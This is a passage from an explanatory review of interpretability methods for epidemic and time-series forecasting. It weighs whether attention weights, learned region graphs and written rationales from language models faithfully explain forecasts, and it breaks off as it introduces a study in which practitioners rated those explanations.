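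Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, explain why averaging the weights across layers misleads and propose a correction called GAtt. In their example, a link from a neighbour to the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so the average is 0.575. But the neighbour's information reaches the target's final summary by two routes. It arrives directly in the second layer, with a weight of 0.25. It also enters the target's own summary in the first layer, with a weight of 0.9, and that summary has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. GAtt multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

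Averaging can rank links in the opposite order from GAtt. Suppose a distant region has a link to the neighbour but none to the target, and this link has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, well above the neighbour's 0.575. But the distant region's information can reach the target only by passing to the neighbour in the first layer and on to the target in the second, so GAtt gives this link 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The link's weight in the second layer has no effect on the target. A map of averaged weights would show the distant link as the most important, although it contributes less than half as much as the direct link.

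Shin and colleagues tested both kinds of score by weakening one link at a time in trained networks and measuring how much the network's confidence in its answer fell. They used 100 randomly chosen targets in each of seven real-world datasets, where the task was to classify items such as papers linked by citations. For a standard graph attention network, the correlation between a link's score and the fall in confidence was 0.69 to 0.88 with GAtt and 0.05 to 0.37 with averaging. Both scores use the same weights, so testing only the average would have made the attention weights look like a poor guide to what the network relied on, when the problem was the averaging.

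The correction worked much less well for GATv2, a later version of the network, where the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.27 with GAtt and close to zero with averaging. GAtt's scores still predicted fairly well which links would change the network's answer, but they were poor at predicting how much its confidence would change. Shin and colleagues did not systematically study how the design of the attention step affects GAtt, so a developer can't assume that the better results will hold for another model.

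They also compared the scores with changes in entropy, the measure of unpredictability that InfoSHAP uses. The correlations with GAtt ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 for the standard network and from about 0 to 0.17 for GATv2. This is some evidence that attention can show what made a prediction more or less certain. But the networks predicted categories, and the spread of a hospital admissions forecast may behave differently.

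Another test used a simulated network with a few infected nodes, where the correct explanation was the path from an infected node to the target. The researchers measured how often a link on that path scored higher than a link elsewhere, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For GATv2, it happened 47% of the time with averaging and 86% with GAtt.

### Tests on forecasting models

*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) points out that most of the early debate concerned recurrent networks for text. It tests a model that forecasts electricity demand in Panama for the next 24 hours. The model summarizes the past week's demand, then uses that summary as a query over 24 items, each containing weather and calendar data for one of the coming hours. Someone looking at the weights might assume that the hour with the highest weight explains when the model expects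 demand to peak.

In 31 test windows from January 2019, the forecast peak matched the actual peak hour 52% of the time, with a median error of 0 hours. The hour with the highest attention weight never matched the actual peak hour and was off by a median of 5 hours. The weights were also spread almost evenly around the peak, and the peak hour and the hours on either side received only 1.16 times as much weight as equal weighting would give them.

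Yet a developer who checked the heat map only for stability and sensitivity to the input would have approved it. The weights were stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each window's weights and the overall average. They also depended on the input, becoming nearly uniform when the researchers replaced the weather data with average values.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka then compared three versions of the model, trained from different random starting points, on 30 windows. The forecast peaks had a median error of 0 hours in all three, but the attention peaks were off by 4.5, 6 and 1 hours. A developer who had trained only the third version might have thought that attention explained the peak fairly well.

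These results refute one reading of the weights, but the weights could still be faithful in another sense. The model uses one set of weights to help produce all 24 hourly forecasts, and the items they weight contain weather, not demand. A hot afternoon could matter to the whole day's forecast without being the hour of the peak. Repeating the previous week's demand located the peak just as well, so the model may have got the timing from past demand. Nobody masked individual hours to see which ones the forecast depended on.

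Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) masked attention weights in *CVTA*, and their results supported using the weights to identify what a forecast relied on. CVTA is a network that predicts the next measurement in irregular data, such as blood tests in intensive care. It attends to the latest value and recent trend of each variable. On a dataset with 37 variables, they masked the three with the highest weights and rescaled the rest. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's usual error on that dataset. When they masked the three variables with the lowest weights, the error barely changed.

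This is good evidence that the model uses its attention step, but the test is easy to pass. In one of Joshi and Hauskrecht's examples, a patient with high blood lactate, the top three variables held about half the total weight. Masking them removes about half of what the network averages, while masking the bottom three removes very little. They did not report a comparison with three randomly chosen variables. They also measured the error rather than the change in the prediction. A prediction can change a lot while its error stays the same, for instance by moving from 10 above the true value to 10 below it.

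For the same patient, the attention weights leave out the largest part of the forecast. CVTA adds a correction to the latest value, and attention determines only the correction. The latest lactate value was 16.96, and the model added 4.13 based on recent values and 0.24 based on trends, for a prediction of 21.33. Bicarbonate had the highest attention weight, 0.22, and lactate came second with 0.17. A doctor might conclude that the prediction relied more on bicarbonate than on lactate, although the last lactate measurement made up 80% of the predicted level.

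A broader comparison by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, covered several models with built-in explanations. For each model, the researchers took the small share of past data that its explanation ranked highest, between 14% and 20% depending on the dataset. They measured how far the forecast moved when they deleted those inputs, and how far it moved when they kept only those inputs. A good explanation should produce a large movement in the first case and a small one in the second. Their score is the first movement minus the second, with both expressed relative to the effect of masking everything:

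| Model and its explanation | Transformer data, hourly | Transformer data, every 15 minutes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT: attention multiplied by variable weights | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| PatchDecomp: contribution of each stretch of time | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| DLinear: weights in a linear formula | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| IB-Forecast: the inputs the model selected | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

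The transformer data come from electrical equipment in China. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transparent design does not guarantee a faithful explanation, and the negative scores for TFT and PatchDecomp support this conclusion. But the two models failed in different ways. On the hourly data, deleting the inputs that TFT ranked highest moved its forecast 80% as far as masking everything did, so those inputs mattered. TFT's score was negative because keeping only those inputs moved the forecast more than twice as far as masking everything did. For PatchDecomp, deleting the top inputs moved the forecast only 19% as far.

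A correct explanation can still get a low score. DLinear's forecast is a weighted sum of past values with known weights, so its explanation is exact. It scored only 0.39 on the hourly data because the forecast depends a little on every value in the window, and no 14% of the data can replace the rest. PatchDecomp's contributions also add up exactly to its forecast, so they correctly describe what the model added together. But they don't show how the forecast would change if part of the input were removed, because removing it also changes the attention weights.

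IB-Forecast, the researchers' own model, has an advantage in this test because they built it to forecast from a small selection of inputs. Its explanation also leaves out the average level and spread of the recent data and the usual seasonal pattern, which the model treats as background. In a flu forecast, this background would include the normal winter rise and the current number of cases. A week the model did not select could still affect the forecast by changing the average level.

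Only Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, included data on influenza-like illness. They tested explanations of MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting network, by replacing the highest-ranked past time steps with the dataset's average. An explanation passed for a given forecast horizon if this changed the forecast by a minimum proportion and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked steps did. On the illness data, attention passed at 15.6% of horizons and a random ranking at 17.0%. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient as the inputs move from a neutral baseline to their actual values, passed at 76.1%.

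Li and colleagues also measured the average change in the flu forecast as they removed more and more of the top-ranked steps. By this measure, attention did a little better than random, with a change of 0.061 against 0.038 for a random ranking, but integrated gradients reached 0.177. The results are preliminary and come from one network. The horizons also run to 72 steps, well over a year for weekly counts, so the pass rates are of little use for judging explanations of forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the range that matters to a hospital. Even so, a developer who wants to explain such a network's flu forecasts has better options than its attention weights.

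### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how much processing separates the weights from the raw inputs or from the forecast. The more there is, the less a reader can infer directly from the weights. CVTA applies attention once to the latest data, processes the result a little more, and adds it to the last value. In the electricity model, the attention result passes through several more layers, which mix it with information about past demand. TFT runs the data through a recurrent network before its attention step, so each item already contains information about earlier times.

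Whether attention is faithful also depends on the data. In the tests by Li and colleagues, attention in the same network passed at 54% of horizons on weather data, compared with 7% for a random ranking. TFT also did better on weather data in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, although that was a different dataset with a separately trained model. A developer who has shown that attention is faithful for one disease or country therefore needs to test it again for another.

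The researchers also tested different claims. Akamatsu and Yamanaka asked whether the highest weight marks the time of the peak, and Joshi and Hauskrecht asked whether accuracy depends on the variables with high weights. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a small set of inputs is enough to reproduce the forecast. The same weights could pass one of these tests and fail another. Even if region A had the highest weight in the computation, a separate test is needed to show that the forecast would have been lower without it.

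### How to test the weights in an epidemic model

A health agency could ask developers to test attention weights before publishing them as an explanation. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tests a different kind of explanation, but its method is a useful model. Kechyn hid the inputs to a grocery sales forecast one after another, starting with those the explanation ranked as most important, and measured how quickly the forecast changed. He then hid all the inputs, revealed them in the same order, and measured how quickly the original forecast returned. He compared the results of both tests with those from a random order. He used 30 randomly chosen sales series and repeated the calculation with five random seeds.

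For a model that attends to regions, a test could go as follows:

1. Write down the claim before looking at the results, for example that the two-week-ahead forecast relied more on region A than on any other region.
2. Mask region A's weight, rescale the others and rerun the forecast. If the model has several attention layers, use GAtt's scores in place of averages to choose which region to mask.
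3. Replace region A's data as well, because they may reach the forecast by a route that avoids the attention step, as the last lactate value does in CVTA.
4. Repeat both steps with many randomly chosen regions. Region A should have a clearly larger effect than most of them.
5. Swap the weights of regions A and B, then give all regions equal weight. If the forecast hardly changes, the weights do not explain it, or the regions contain the same information.
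6. Retrain the model with at least several new random seeds and repeat the test. If region A leads in one version and region B in another while the forecasts agree, the explanation should name both.
7. Record the change in every quantile of the forecast, and not only in the median.

The last step matters because an input can change the width of the interval without changing the median. Suppose the median is 1,000 admissions and the 80% interval runs from 800 to 1,200. When the analyst masks region A, the median stays at 1,000 but the interval widens to 700 to 1,300. Region A's data had therefore narrowed the interval by 200 admissions, an effect that a test of the median alone would miss. If the forecast is bell-shaped, masking region A raises the probability of more than 1,200 admissions from 10% to about 20%, which could be enough to change a hospital's decision.

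None of the 2026 tests on forecasters measured whether attention weights explain the width of a forecast range. Zheng and colleagues even removed the part of TFT that produces quantiles so that they could train it in the same way as the other models.

One heat map may also be unable to explain both a forecast's median and the width of its range. Suppose masking shows that region A has the largest effect on the median, while region B has the largest effect on the width because its reports are often late. If the network uses the same attention weights to calculate both, they can rank only one region first. If that is region A, an official who asked why the range was so wide would be shown the region that matters most for the median.

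Some models, including EpiFNP, draw random numbers as they forecast, which can distort the results. The analyst should use the same draws with and without the mask, or average over enough draws to make the noise small. Neighbouring weeks also share most of their input data, as Akamatsu and Yamanaka note about their own test windows, so fifty weekly forecasts from two winters are much weaker evidence than fifty independent cases. Results should come from as many seasons as possible, with the weeks around the peak reported separately.

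An explanation that does well on average can also fail for individual forecasts. In Kechyn's tests, the explanation clearly beat a random order on average, but the standard deviation of its advantage across series was larger than the mean. An agency that publishes a heat map each week should run at least the masking test on that week's forecast.

### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to masking is that it can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, as InfoSHAP's random combinations of inputs can. If every January in the training data had flu cases, setting January's counts to zero could change the forecast a great deal because the input is so unusual, even if the model had given January little attention.

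Comparing the result with random masks answers part of this objection, because random masks also produce inputs unlike the training data. But removing the peak of an epidemic leaves a much less realistic curve than removing a quiet week in October, so the most important weeks may also be the ones whose removal makes the input least like the training data.

Shin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by weakening a link instead of deleting it. They set its score to zero before the network converted the scores into weights, so the weights still added up to one. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, doing this to the first item lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21. However, doing it to the third item would change nothing, because that score is already zero, and doing it to an item with a negative score would raise the item's weight. Adding 10 to all three scores would not alter the original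 weights, but setting the first score to zero would then remove that item almost completely. The size of the disturbance therefore depends partly on the overall level of the network's scores, which is arbitrary.

Another option is to replace the data with realistic values. Zheng and colleagues replaced each deleted value with what each model would treat as normal. For IB-Forecast, this was the usual seasonal pattern at the current level. In a flu model, a masked week in January would then look like an ordinary January week in a winter of similar severity. The test now shows how much the forecast depended on what was unusual about that week, so a perfectly typical week will appear to have no influence.

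Li and colleagues generated altered histories by rearranging blocks of past data and slightly changing the strength of the regular cycles, which keeps the curves continuous and seasonal. They used these histories to fit simple models that imitate the network near one forecast. The explanations from these models did worse than the main version of their method on all four datasets. On the flu data, the pass rate was 50.6% for these explanations and 67.1% for the main version. Realistic inputs evidently don't guarantee a faithful explanation. In the pass test, they replaced data with a plain average, which is open to the original objection.

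A developer could also retrain the model with parts of the input missing, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. But the test would then describe a different model from the one in use, as with the conformal method, so it makes more sense to train the agency's model this way from the start. Surveillance data often have real gaps, for instance when a region stops reporting over the holidays, so a model trained to handle missing regions would also be more useful. Masking a region would then reproduce a kind of gap that occurs both in training and in use.

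For models already in use, an analyst can repeat the test with two or three kinds of replacement, such as last year's values, the seasonal average and data from a similar region. If region A has the largest effect every time, that result is unlikely to be due to any one replacement being unusual. If the ranking changes with the replacement, the developers should not tell officials that the forecast relied mainly on region A.

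## Do learned graphs reveal how disease or behaviour spreads?

Models that forecast several regions together often link them in a graph, so that the forecast for one region can use data from the others. On a map, these links look like routes of infection, and developers sometimes describe them that way. The links may only reflect how the model combines data, but an official who believes the description might restrict travel along the strongest one.

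### Where the links come from

Modellers can specify the links in a graph neural network, for instance from shared borders or travel records, or let the network learn them. *A Review of Graph Neural Networks in Epidemic Modeling* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers turned to learned links because a map of neighbouring regions poorly represents the real connections in an epidemic, and data on connections are sometimes missing.

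Cola-GNN, which forecasts influenza-like illness, learns its links with a form of attention. Its score for the link from region j to region i is

aᵢⱼ = v · g(Wˢhᵢ + Wᵗhⱼ + bˢ) + bᵛ

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's summaries of past illness in the two regions, g is a simple nonlinear function, and all the other quantities are learned in training. The formula multiplies the two summaries by different matrices, so the link from Tokyo to Osaka can be stronger than the link from Osaka to Tokyo.

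Cola-GNN computes each score from the two summaries alone, then combines the scores with a map of which regions share a border. If two Japanese prefectures had identical influenza curves, both would get the same initial score as a source for Tokyo, even if a million people a week travelled to Tokyo from one and almost nobody from the other.

Researchers have described the scores in stronger terms than this. In *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced Cola-GNN as a way "to model disease propagation over time" and called its results interpretable. Liu and colleagues interpret the score as the impact of location j on location i. *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Combination* (2025) describes the attention step as capturing "dynamic propagation relationships between regions".

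In some models, a link does represent a route of infection. In the network version of the susceptible–infected–recovered model, j infects i at the rate β × Aᵢⱼ × Sᵢ × Iⱼ, where β is the transmission rate, Aᵢⱼ the link, Sᵢ the probability that i is susceptible and Iⱼ the probability that j is infected. If Aᵢⱼ is set to zero, j can no longer infect i directly, so the modeller can calculate the effect of closing that route. Setting the same link to zero in Cola-GNN only shows what the model would forecast for i with less of j's data.

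Liu and colleagues list two similar models whose graphs change over time. EpiGNN combines attention with graph and recurrent layers, much as Cola-GNN does. CausalGNN adds a compartmental model. The flows between its compartments have a causal meaning, but the links between regions don't necessarily have one, because a model can track infection and recovery inside each region and still use whichever links improve the forecast.

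A fixed graph cannot reveal anything about spread, because the developers supplied it. *Spatio-temporal Stochastic Graph-based Learning for Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Sotomayor Valenzuela, Cramb and Wraith, 2026) uses a fixed graph that links each of the 3,218 counties in its United States data to the counties it borders, and gives every link the same strength. The graph contains no randomness; "stochastic" refers to the model's last step, which draws each prediction from a normal distribution.

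The results of Sotomayor Valenzuela and colleagues also suggest that the neighbours' data gave little early warning. Forecasts of COVID-19 cases from their model and four other graph-based models ran about a week behind the actual counts. For chickenpox in Hungary, versions of their model without a graph followed the fluctuations around the peaks slightly better. The researchers say their results are of limited use for interpreting public health policy.

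### Retraining, and comparison with real roads

If learned links describe real connections, retraining the model should produce roughly the same links, and they should resemble the real network where that network is known. Nobody has a complete map of how influenza travels between regions, so an early test used road traffic. *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* (Zügner, Aubet and colleagues, 2021) compared four models that learn a graph while they learn to forecast. One dataset came from 207 traffic sensors on Los Angeles highways, where the researchers could calculate the road distance between any two sensors.

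They trained each model five times and correlated the scores for the links, first between training runs and then with the road graph:

| Model | Correlation between training runs | Correlation with the road graph |
|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| GTS | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| MTGNN | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GTS, with a penalty for departing from the road graph | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Without the road graph, the highest correlation between runs was 0.36, so one run's scores account for only about 13% of the variation in another's. The agreement in the last row doesn't count as a discovery because the researchers gave that version the road graph during training.

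MTGNN learned unrelated sets of links in different runs. Zügner and colleagues suspect that its design passes very little training signal to the part that learns the graph. If so, a map of its links would mostly reflect the model's random starting values.

They also replaced or removed the learned graphs and measured the error of forecasts one hour ahead. Replacing GTS's graph with a random one raised its error by 4%, while removing the graph raised it by 22%. GTS therefore benefited much more from having a graph than from learning which sensors to link. The researchers think the benefit comes from sparsity, meaning that each sensor exchanges information with only a few others. MTGNN's error changed by less than 1% whether its graph was replaced or removed.

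Learned links mattered more on data from a water-treatment plant, where a random graph raised GTS's error by 24%, so the model had evidently found useful relationships between the plant's sensors. But useful links need not be real connections. The graph GTS learned for Los Angeles was essentially uncorrelated with the actual road graph, yet its error rose by 3% when the researchers gave it the road graph instead. GTS also did about 4% worse with the true graph on simulated data, even though the researchers had generated the data by spreading values along that graph.

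None of this contradicts what Shang, Chen and Bi (2021) claimed for GTS. In *Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series*, they write that the graph is meant to improve forecasts, and that they are not trying to identify causes or recover a true graph. They add that the road network may not contain the most useful relationships for forecasting traffic. A learned graph that correlates weakly with the road network may therefore still improve forecasts, but it can't be presented as a map of the roads.

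GTS gives each possible link a probability and draws the graph at random from those probabilities, as EpiFNP does with past seasons. Someone who saw a link probability of 0.9 on an epidemic map might easily mistake it for a 90% chance that the disease passes between two regions.

Shang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when the learned graph is pushed towards one that people already believe in. For sensors on the US power grid, they strengthened the penalty for departing from a given graph until the learned one was much closer to it, and the error of hour-ahead forecasts rose by 24%. The given graph was only a rough guess, because the data did not include the grid's layout. On the traffic data, they report that a moderate penalty brought the graph close to the road network with a slight loss of accuracy.

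More recent work gives some evidence that the right links matter. *Graph-Augmented LSTM for Forecasting Sparse Anomalies in Graph-Structured Time Series* (Pillai, 2025) used the Los Angeles road graph to detect sudden drops in traffic speed. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies caught, was 0.85 with the real roads, 0.80 with no graph and 0.77 with shuffled links. This evidence is weak because Pillai planted the anomalies in the data, and the paper's text and tables disagree in places. Pillai also supplied the graph, so the experiment did not test whether a network could find the right links itself.

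In *MOSAIC* (Jalali and Shoaran, 2026), a study of epilepsy, a network detects seizures from electrodes in the brain and learns links between the electrodes for each two-second recording. On one dataset, learning the links did not by itself improve detection. Agreement with expert labels, measured by Cohen's kappa in percent, was 48.3 with learned links and 48.8 when every link had the same weight. It rose to 51.1 when training also pulled each recording's links towards a running average for the same patient, which made the links vary only about a quarter as much.

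Jalali and Shoaran credit this improvement to the added stability, not to learning the links as such. They also point out that averaging a model's own output cannot correct a systematic bias. For the same reason, if an epidemic modeller finds the same links in ten training runs, the links are stable but could still be wrong in the same way every time.

### Mask-wearing and worry about infection

A learned graph whose nodes are attitudes and habits cannot be checked against a known network, such as a road map. In *TrendGNN*, Tian and Srivastava (2025) used 26 signals from a large COVID-19 survey in 26 US states, covering symptoms, mask-wearing, testing, vaccination and trust in institutions. They wanted to understand how these influence each other, partly so that future simulations could include behaviour and beliefs.

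TrendGNN's graph is built and not learned. For each signal, the developers keep links to the five others in the same state whose trends are most similar, allowing for shifts in time. No link crosses a state border, so the graph cannot show anything spreading from one state to another. The developers then train a graph neural network on these links and compare it with other models. The errors below are averages over the four categories of signal, with every signal rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

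| Model | Error one week ahead | Error four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.0837 | 0.1459 |
| Transformer, without a graph | 0.0896 | 0.1353 |
| Graph network, random links | 0.0880 | 0.1219 |
| Graph network, all signals in a state linked | 0.0888 | 0.1203 |
| TrendGNN, links by similar trend | 0.0871 | 0.1165 |

TrendGNN's links reduced forecast error by 1% compared with random links at one week ahead, and by 4% at four weeks. At one week, the older ARIMA method did better than any of the graph networks. At four weeks, TrendGNN was clearly better than the transformer, but the network with random links achieved about 70% of that improvement.

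The benefit of TrendGNN's links varied by category. In forecasts four weeks ahead, they reduced the error by 9% for behaviour, 5% for health, 2% for testing and vaccination, and less than 1% for beliefs and demographics. The evidence that the links are meaningful is therefore strongest for behaviour, the category that includes mask-wearing.

Even so, these gains don't support Tian and Srivastava's statement that mask-wearing was "strongly shaped by" safety concerns, local illness reports and worry about infection. They identified these links with a method that looks for the smallest change to the graph that would cancel its advantage over random links, then counted how often each link came up across states and weeks. (They describe the method's target as an error "at or below" that of the random graph, but presumably mean "at or above", since TrendGNN's average error was already below it.)

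Links that appear often in the learned graphs help the model predict mask-wearing slightly better than random links would. "Strongly shaped" is a claim about why people wear masks, which better prediction does not establish. News of a local outbreak, for example, could make people both more worried and more likely to wear a mask, in which case worry would predict mask-wearing without causing it.

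The paper's account of hospitalization is harder to defend. It reports that deaths were among the strongest influences on it, but people who die of COVID-19 in hospital are admitted before they die, so deaths are unlikely to be a main cause of admissions. Deaths probably help forecast admissions because both rise and fall with the same wave of infection.

Some of the survey's percentages could also move together because they are calculated from the same group of people. One signal is the share who say they don't need a vaccine because they have already had COVID-19, and another is the share who say they don't need one because they don't spend time with high-risk people. Both are percentages of the people who gave at least one reason for thinking a vaccine unnecessary. As more people get vaccinated, this group changes, and both percentages may change even if nobody changes their mind.

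Tian and Srivastava suggest that future work use causal structures to separate true drivers from correlations. Until then, their graph can fairly be read as showing only that worry about infection helped to predict mask-wearing.

### What a list of scores leaves out

A graph does have one advantage over a ranking of inputs, in that it pairs each source with a target. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint, criticizes what it calls flat attribution, which gives each input a single score at each point in time. Such a score can't show that an input acts only through another one, as often happens in epidemics, where each week's count depends heavily on the last.

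A simple forecast can repeat last week's count or add last week's rise to that count. If admissions rose from 900 to 1,000 last week, the first method forecasts 1,000 for the coming week. The second forecasts 1,100 because it also uses the earlier count of 900.

Now suppose that counts drift up or down at random, so that, given only the earlier count, the expected count for last week is the same number. If the earlier count was 900, both forecasts would average 900, and if it was 950, both would average 950. A score that measures how much the earlier count shifts the expected forecast will therefore be the same for both models, although one of them ignores that count. To tell them apart, an analyst has to keep last week's count at 1,000 and change only the earlier one from 900 to 950. The first forecast then stays at 1,000, while the second falls to 1,050.

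The preprint proves that a score of this type cannot always separate such models. But some widely used methods did better in its experiments than its text suggests. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, both based on Shapley values, correctly gave a score of zero to an input that the model did not use. They failed another test, in which two models gave the same output on all realistic data and differed only on combinations that never occur. FIT and WinIT, designed for time series, passed both tests but gave a score of zero to an input that the model did use.

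As an alternative, the preprint proposes an array with one value for each combination of source, target and time lag. Most regional graphs have one weight per pair and no lag, so a link from A to B doesn't show whether the forecast used last week's count in A or last month's. The preprint does not yet offer a method that fills in the array reliably.

### When one region predicts another

A link can be stable and faithful to the model and still be useless as a guide to action. Suppose schools reopen in regions A and B on the same day, and the same outbreak follows in both. Region A publishes its cases immediately and region B publishes them a week late:

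| Week | Actual cases in each region | Latest figure from A | Latest figure from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 180 | 180 | 120 |
| 4 | 260 | 260 | 180 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 260 |

In week 4, a model must forecast region B's next figure. Extending B's last rise, from 120 to 180, gives 240. Using region A's latest figure gives 260, which is exactly right, and the same method works every week. A network trained on such data would probably put almost all its weight on the link from A to B, and would do so again after retraining. Masking A's data would make the forecast worse. But stopping all travel from A would not prevent any cases in B, because B's outbreak began in its own schools.

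Statisticians would say that A "Granger-causes" B, meaning that A's past values improve the forecast of B beyond what B's own past values can do. The test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a useful test of prediction, but its name is misleading because A passes it here only because B's reporting is slow.

An analyst can remove this illusion by plotting cases by the date people fell ill, which makes the two curves rise together. Reporting delays can even reverse the direction of a real link. If infection spreads from B to A in one week, but B publishes its cases two weeks late, the published curve for A will rise a week before B's. An official who trusted the graph would restrict travel from A to B and leave the route from B to A open.

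Common causes are harder to remove. If A's schools had reopened a week before B's, A's cases would rise first even if every case were dated correctly. Adding the reopening dates to the model might show that A's cases don't improve the forecast for B, but the analyst has to think of including them. Weather, public holidays, a new variant and a change in testing rules can all affect two regions at different times, and no model can adjust for a cause missing from its data.

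Acting on forecasts can also hide a real link. Suppose infection travels from A to B, and B's health department warns residents whenever its model shows a wave coming from A. If people respond by staying at home, B escapes most of these waves. A network retrained on data from those years may give the link a weight near zero, because high counts in A no longer precede high counts in B. An official who concluded that A posed no risk to B might stop the warnings, leaving B exposed to the next wave.

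Some decisions don't depend on why two regions are linked. A hospital in B, for example, can use A's figures to estimate how many people in its own region are already ill. But the hospital needs to know if the reason for the link stops applying. Suppose B fixes its reporting delay in week 4 and publishes 260 immediately. The network will predict that B's next figure will match A's latest, which is also 260, but the true figure will be 300. Because the link had worked perfectly until then, the network would probably also give a very narrow range around 260, and 300 would fall well outside it.

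### What would justify a causal reading

One way to justify a causal claim is to state a causal model and defend its assumptions. In the network model of infection described earlier, the modeller must specify a transmission rate and a set of routes. Anyone can then calculate the predicted effect of closing a route, and anyone who disagrees can name the assumption they reject, as with a scenario projection. Calling a trained network's weights "propagation" does not supply those assumptions or make that calculation possible. A stated model can also be wrong, so its predictions about interventions still need checking.

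The strongest check is to see what happens to cases when travel changes. Few governments would close roads at random for an experiment, but other events sometimes interrupt travel on some routes and not others. Suppose a rail strike stops most travel from A to B while trains from A to C keep running. Before the strike, cases grow by 30% a week in both B and C. During the strike, after allowing for the time between infection and a positive test, growth slows to 20% in B and stays at 30% in C. If the regions are otherwise comparable, the difference suggests that travel from A accounted for about 10 percentage points of B's growth.

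The analyst would still have to ask what else the strike changed. If it also kept people in B from commuting within their region, some of the slowdown has nothing to do with A. A closure that the government ordered because cases were rising would be much harder to interpret, since the rise may also have made people more careful at the same time.

Travel records help researchers judge whether a link is physically possible and how large its effect could be. Liu and colleagues describe models that base their link weights on recorded flows of travellers between regions. If nobody travels from region A to region B, directly or through other places, A cannot be infecting B, whatever the learned weight.

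If people do travel, their number gives a rough idea of the effect. If 3,500 people a week travel from A to B and one in 1,000 is infectious, about 3.5 infectious people arrive each week. When B has no cases, these arrivals could start an outbreak, and stopping them might usefully delay one. When B already has 2,000 new infections a week, stopping the arrivals would make almost no difference. The effect of the same flow of travellers can therefore change greatly from one month to the next, and a network's weight for the link may not reflect that change.

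Travel data alone don't prove that a route contributes much to the spread of disease. Regions with heavy traffic between them often also share weather, school calendars and employers, which could make their curves similar even if little infection passes between them.

### What a wrong reading could cost

In the schools example, closing the road from A would separate families and keep people from their jobs without preventing any infections. It might do more harm by leading officials to believe they had dealt with the source of the outbreak, so that they waited several weeks before looking at ventilation or testing in B's own schools. People from A could also be blamed for an outbreak they didn't cause.

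Mistakes about behaviour could be as harmful. A health department that took TrendGNN's results literally might try to increase mask-wearing by making people more worried about infection. If outbreaks cause both the worry and the mask-wearing, the campaign would make people more anxious without getting more of them to wear masks. The department could check whether the campaign works by running it first in some randomly chosen counties and comparing mask-wearing there with the rest.

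Agencies can still publish these graphs if the caption keeps to what the developers have tested. For regions A and B, the caption could state that recent figures from A improved the forecast of B's reported cases, that B reports a week later than A, and that nobody has tested whether less travel would reduce cases in B.

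## Can a written rationale from a language model explain a forecast?

A person who knew that region B reports late had to write the caption for regions A and B. A large language model, a neural network that generates text, can produce such sentences automatically, and some epidemic forecasters now build on one. Officials may find written reasons easier to use than a heat map or a graph. But a fluent explanation may not describe how the system calculated the forecast.

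### Where the number and the words come from

A language model can make a forecast without giving reasons. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe forecasting as a text reasoning task. Their system, PandemicLLM, receives about 300 words on a US state's policies, population, virus variants and recent trends, plus an encoded series of hospitalization rates. It returns one of five categories, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase", with a probability but no written rationale.

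An analyst has to change PandemicLLM's input to find out what it relied on. Du and colleagues did this for the autumn of 2022, when the BQ.1 variant was spreading. Including information on variants reduced the error of one version's three-week forecasts by 28% on average and raised its confidence by 20%. The researchers could therefore show, without a rationale, that the forecasts depended on that information.

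EpiMap-LLM, which Hu, Han and Liu (2026) present in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, produces a forecast and a written rationale. One component compresses recent counts into embeddings. Another supplies embeddings that represent how the data arrive, including how often agencies publish them and how they revise them. A ready-made language model combines the two, and a small final network turns the result into a forecast. The language model can also generate a rationale from the same embeddings, but the forecast isn't computed from the rationale, so deleting the rationale wouldn't change the forecast.

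In other designs, the language model produces its output before the forecast is made. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) forecasts hand, foot and mouth disease. Its language model turns evidence into a signal of the likely effect on transmission, a confidence value and a short rationale, and a separate numerical layer then makes the forecast. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) limits the language model to extracting policy events from text. An analyst can delete a wrongly extracted school closure and see how the forecast changes. An analyst can test a transmission signal in the same way, but the accompanying rationale may not match what led the language model to that signal.

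An intermediate step can also be a number that readers can check later. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) have a language model predict next week's intensive care beds, ventilator use and searches for loss of smell. A statistical model then uses these predictions to forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations. If the forecast rose because the language model expected more patients on ventilators, readers could check that prediction against the next week's figures.

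### What 12 practitioners rated

Hu and colleagues asked 12 public-health practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, to review 30 past scenarios from US influenza hospitalization data. The researchers chose periods with reporting anomalies, such as holiday disruptions followed by corrections. For each scenario, the practitioners saw the provisional counts alongside forecasts from ARIMA, EpiMap-LLM, and a neural network called ContiFormer.

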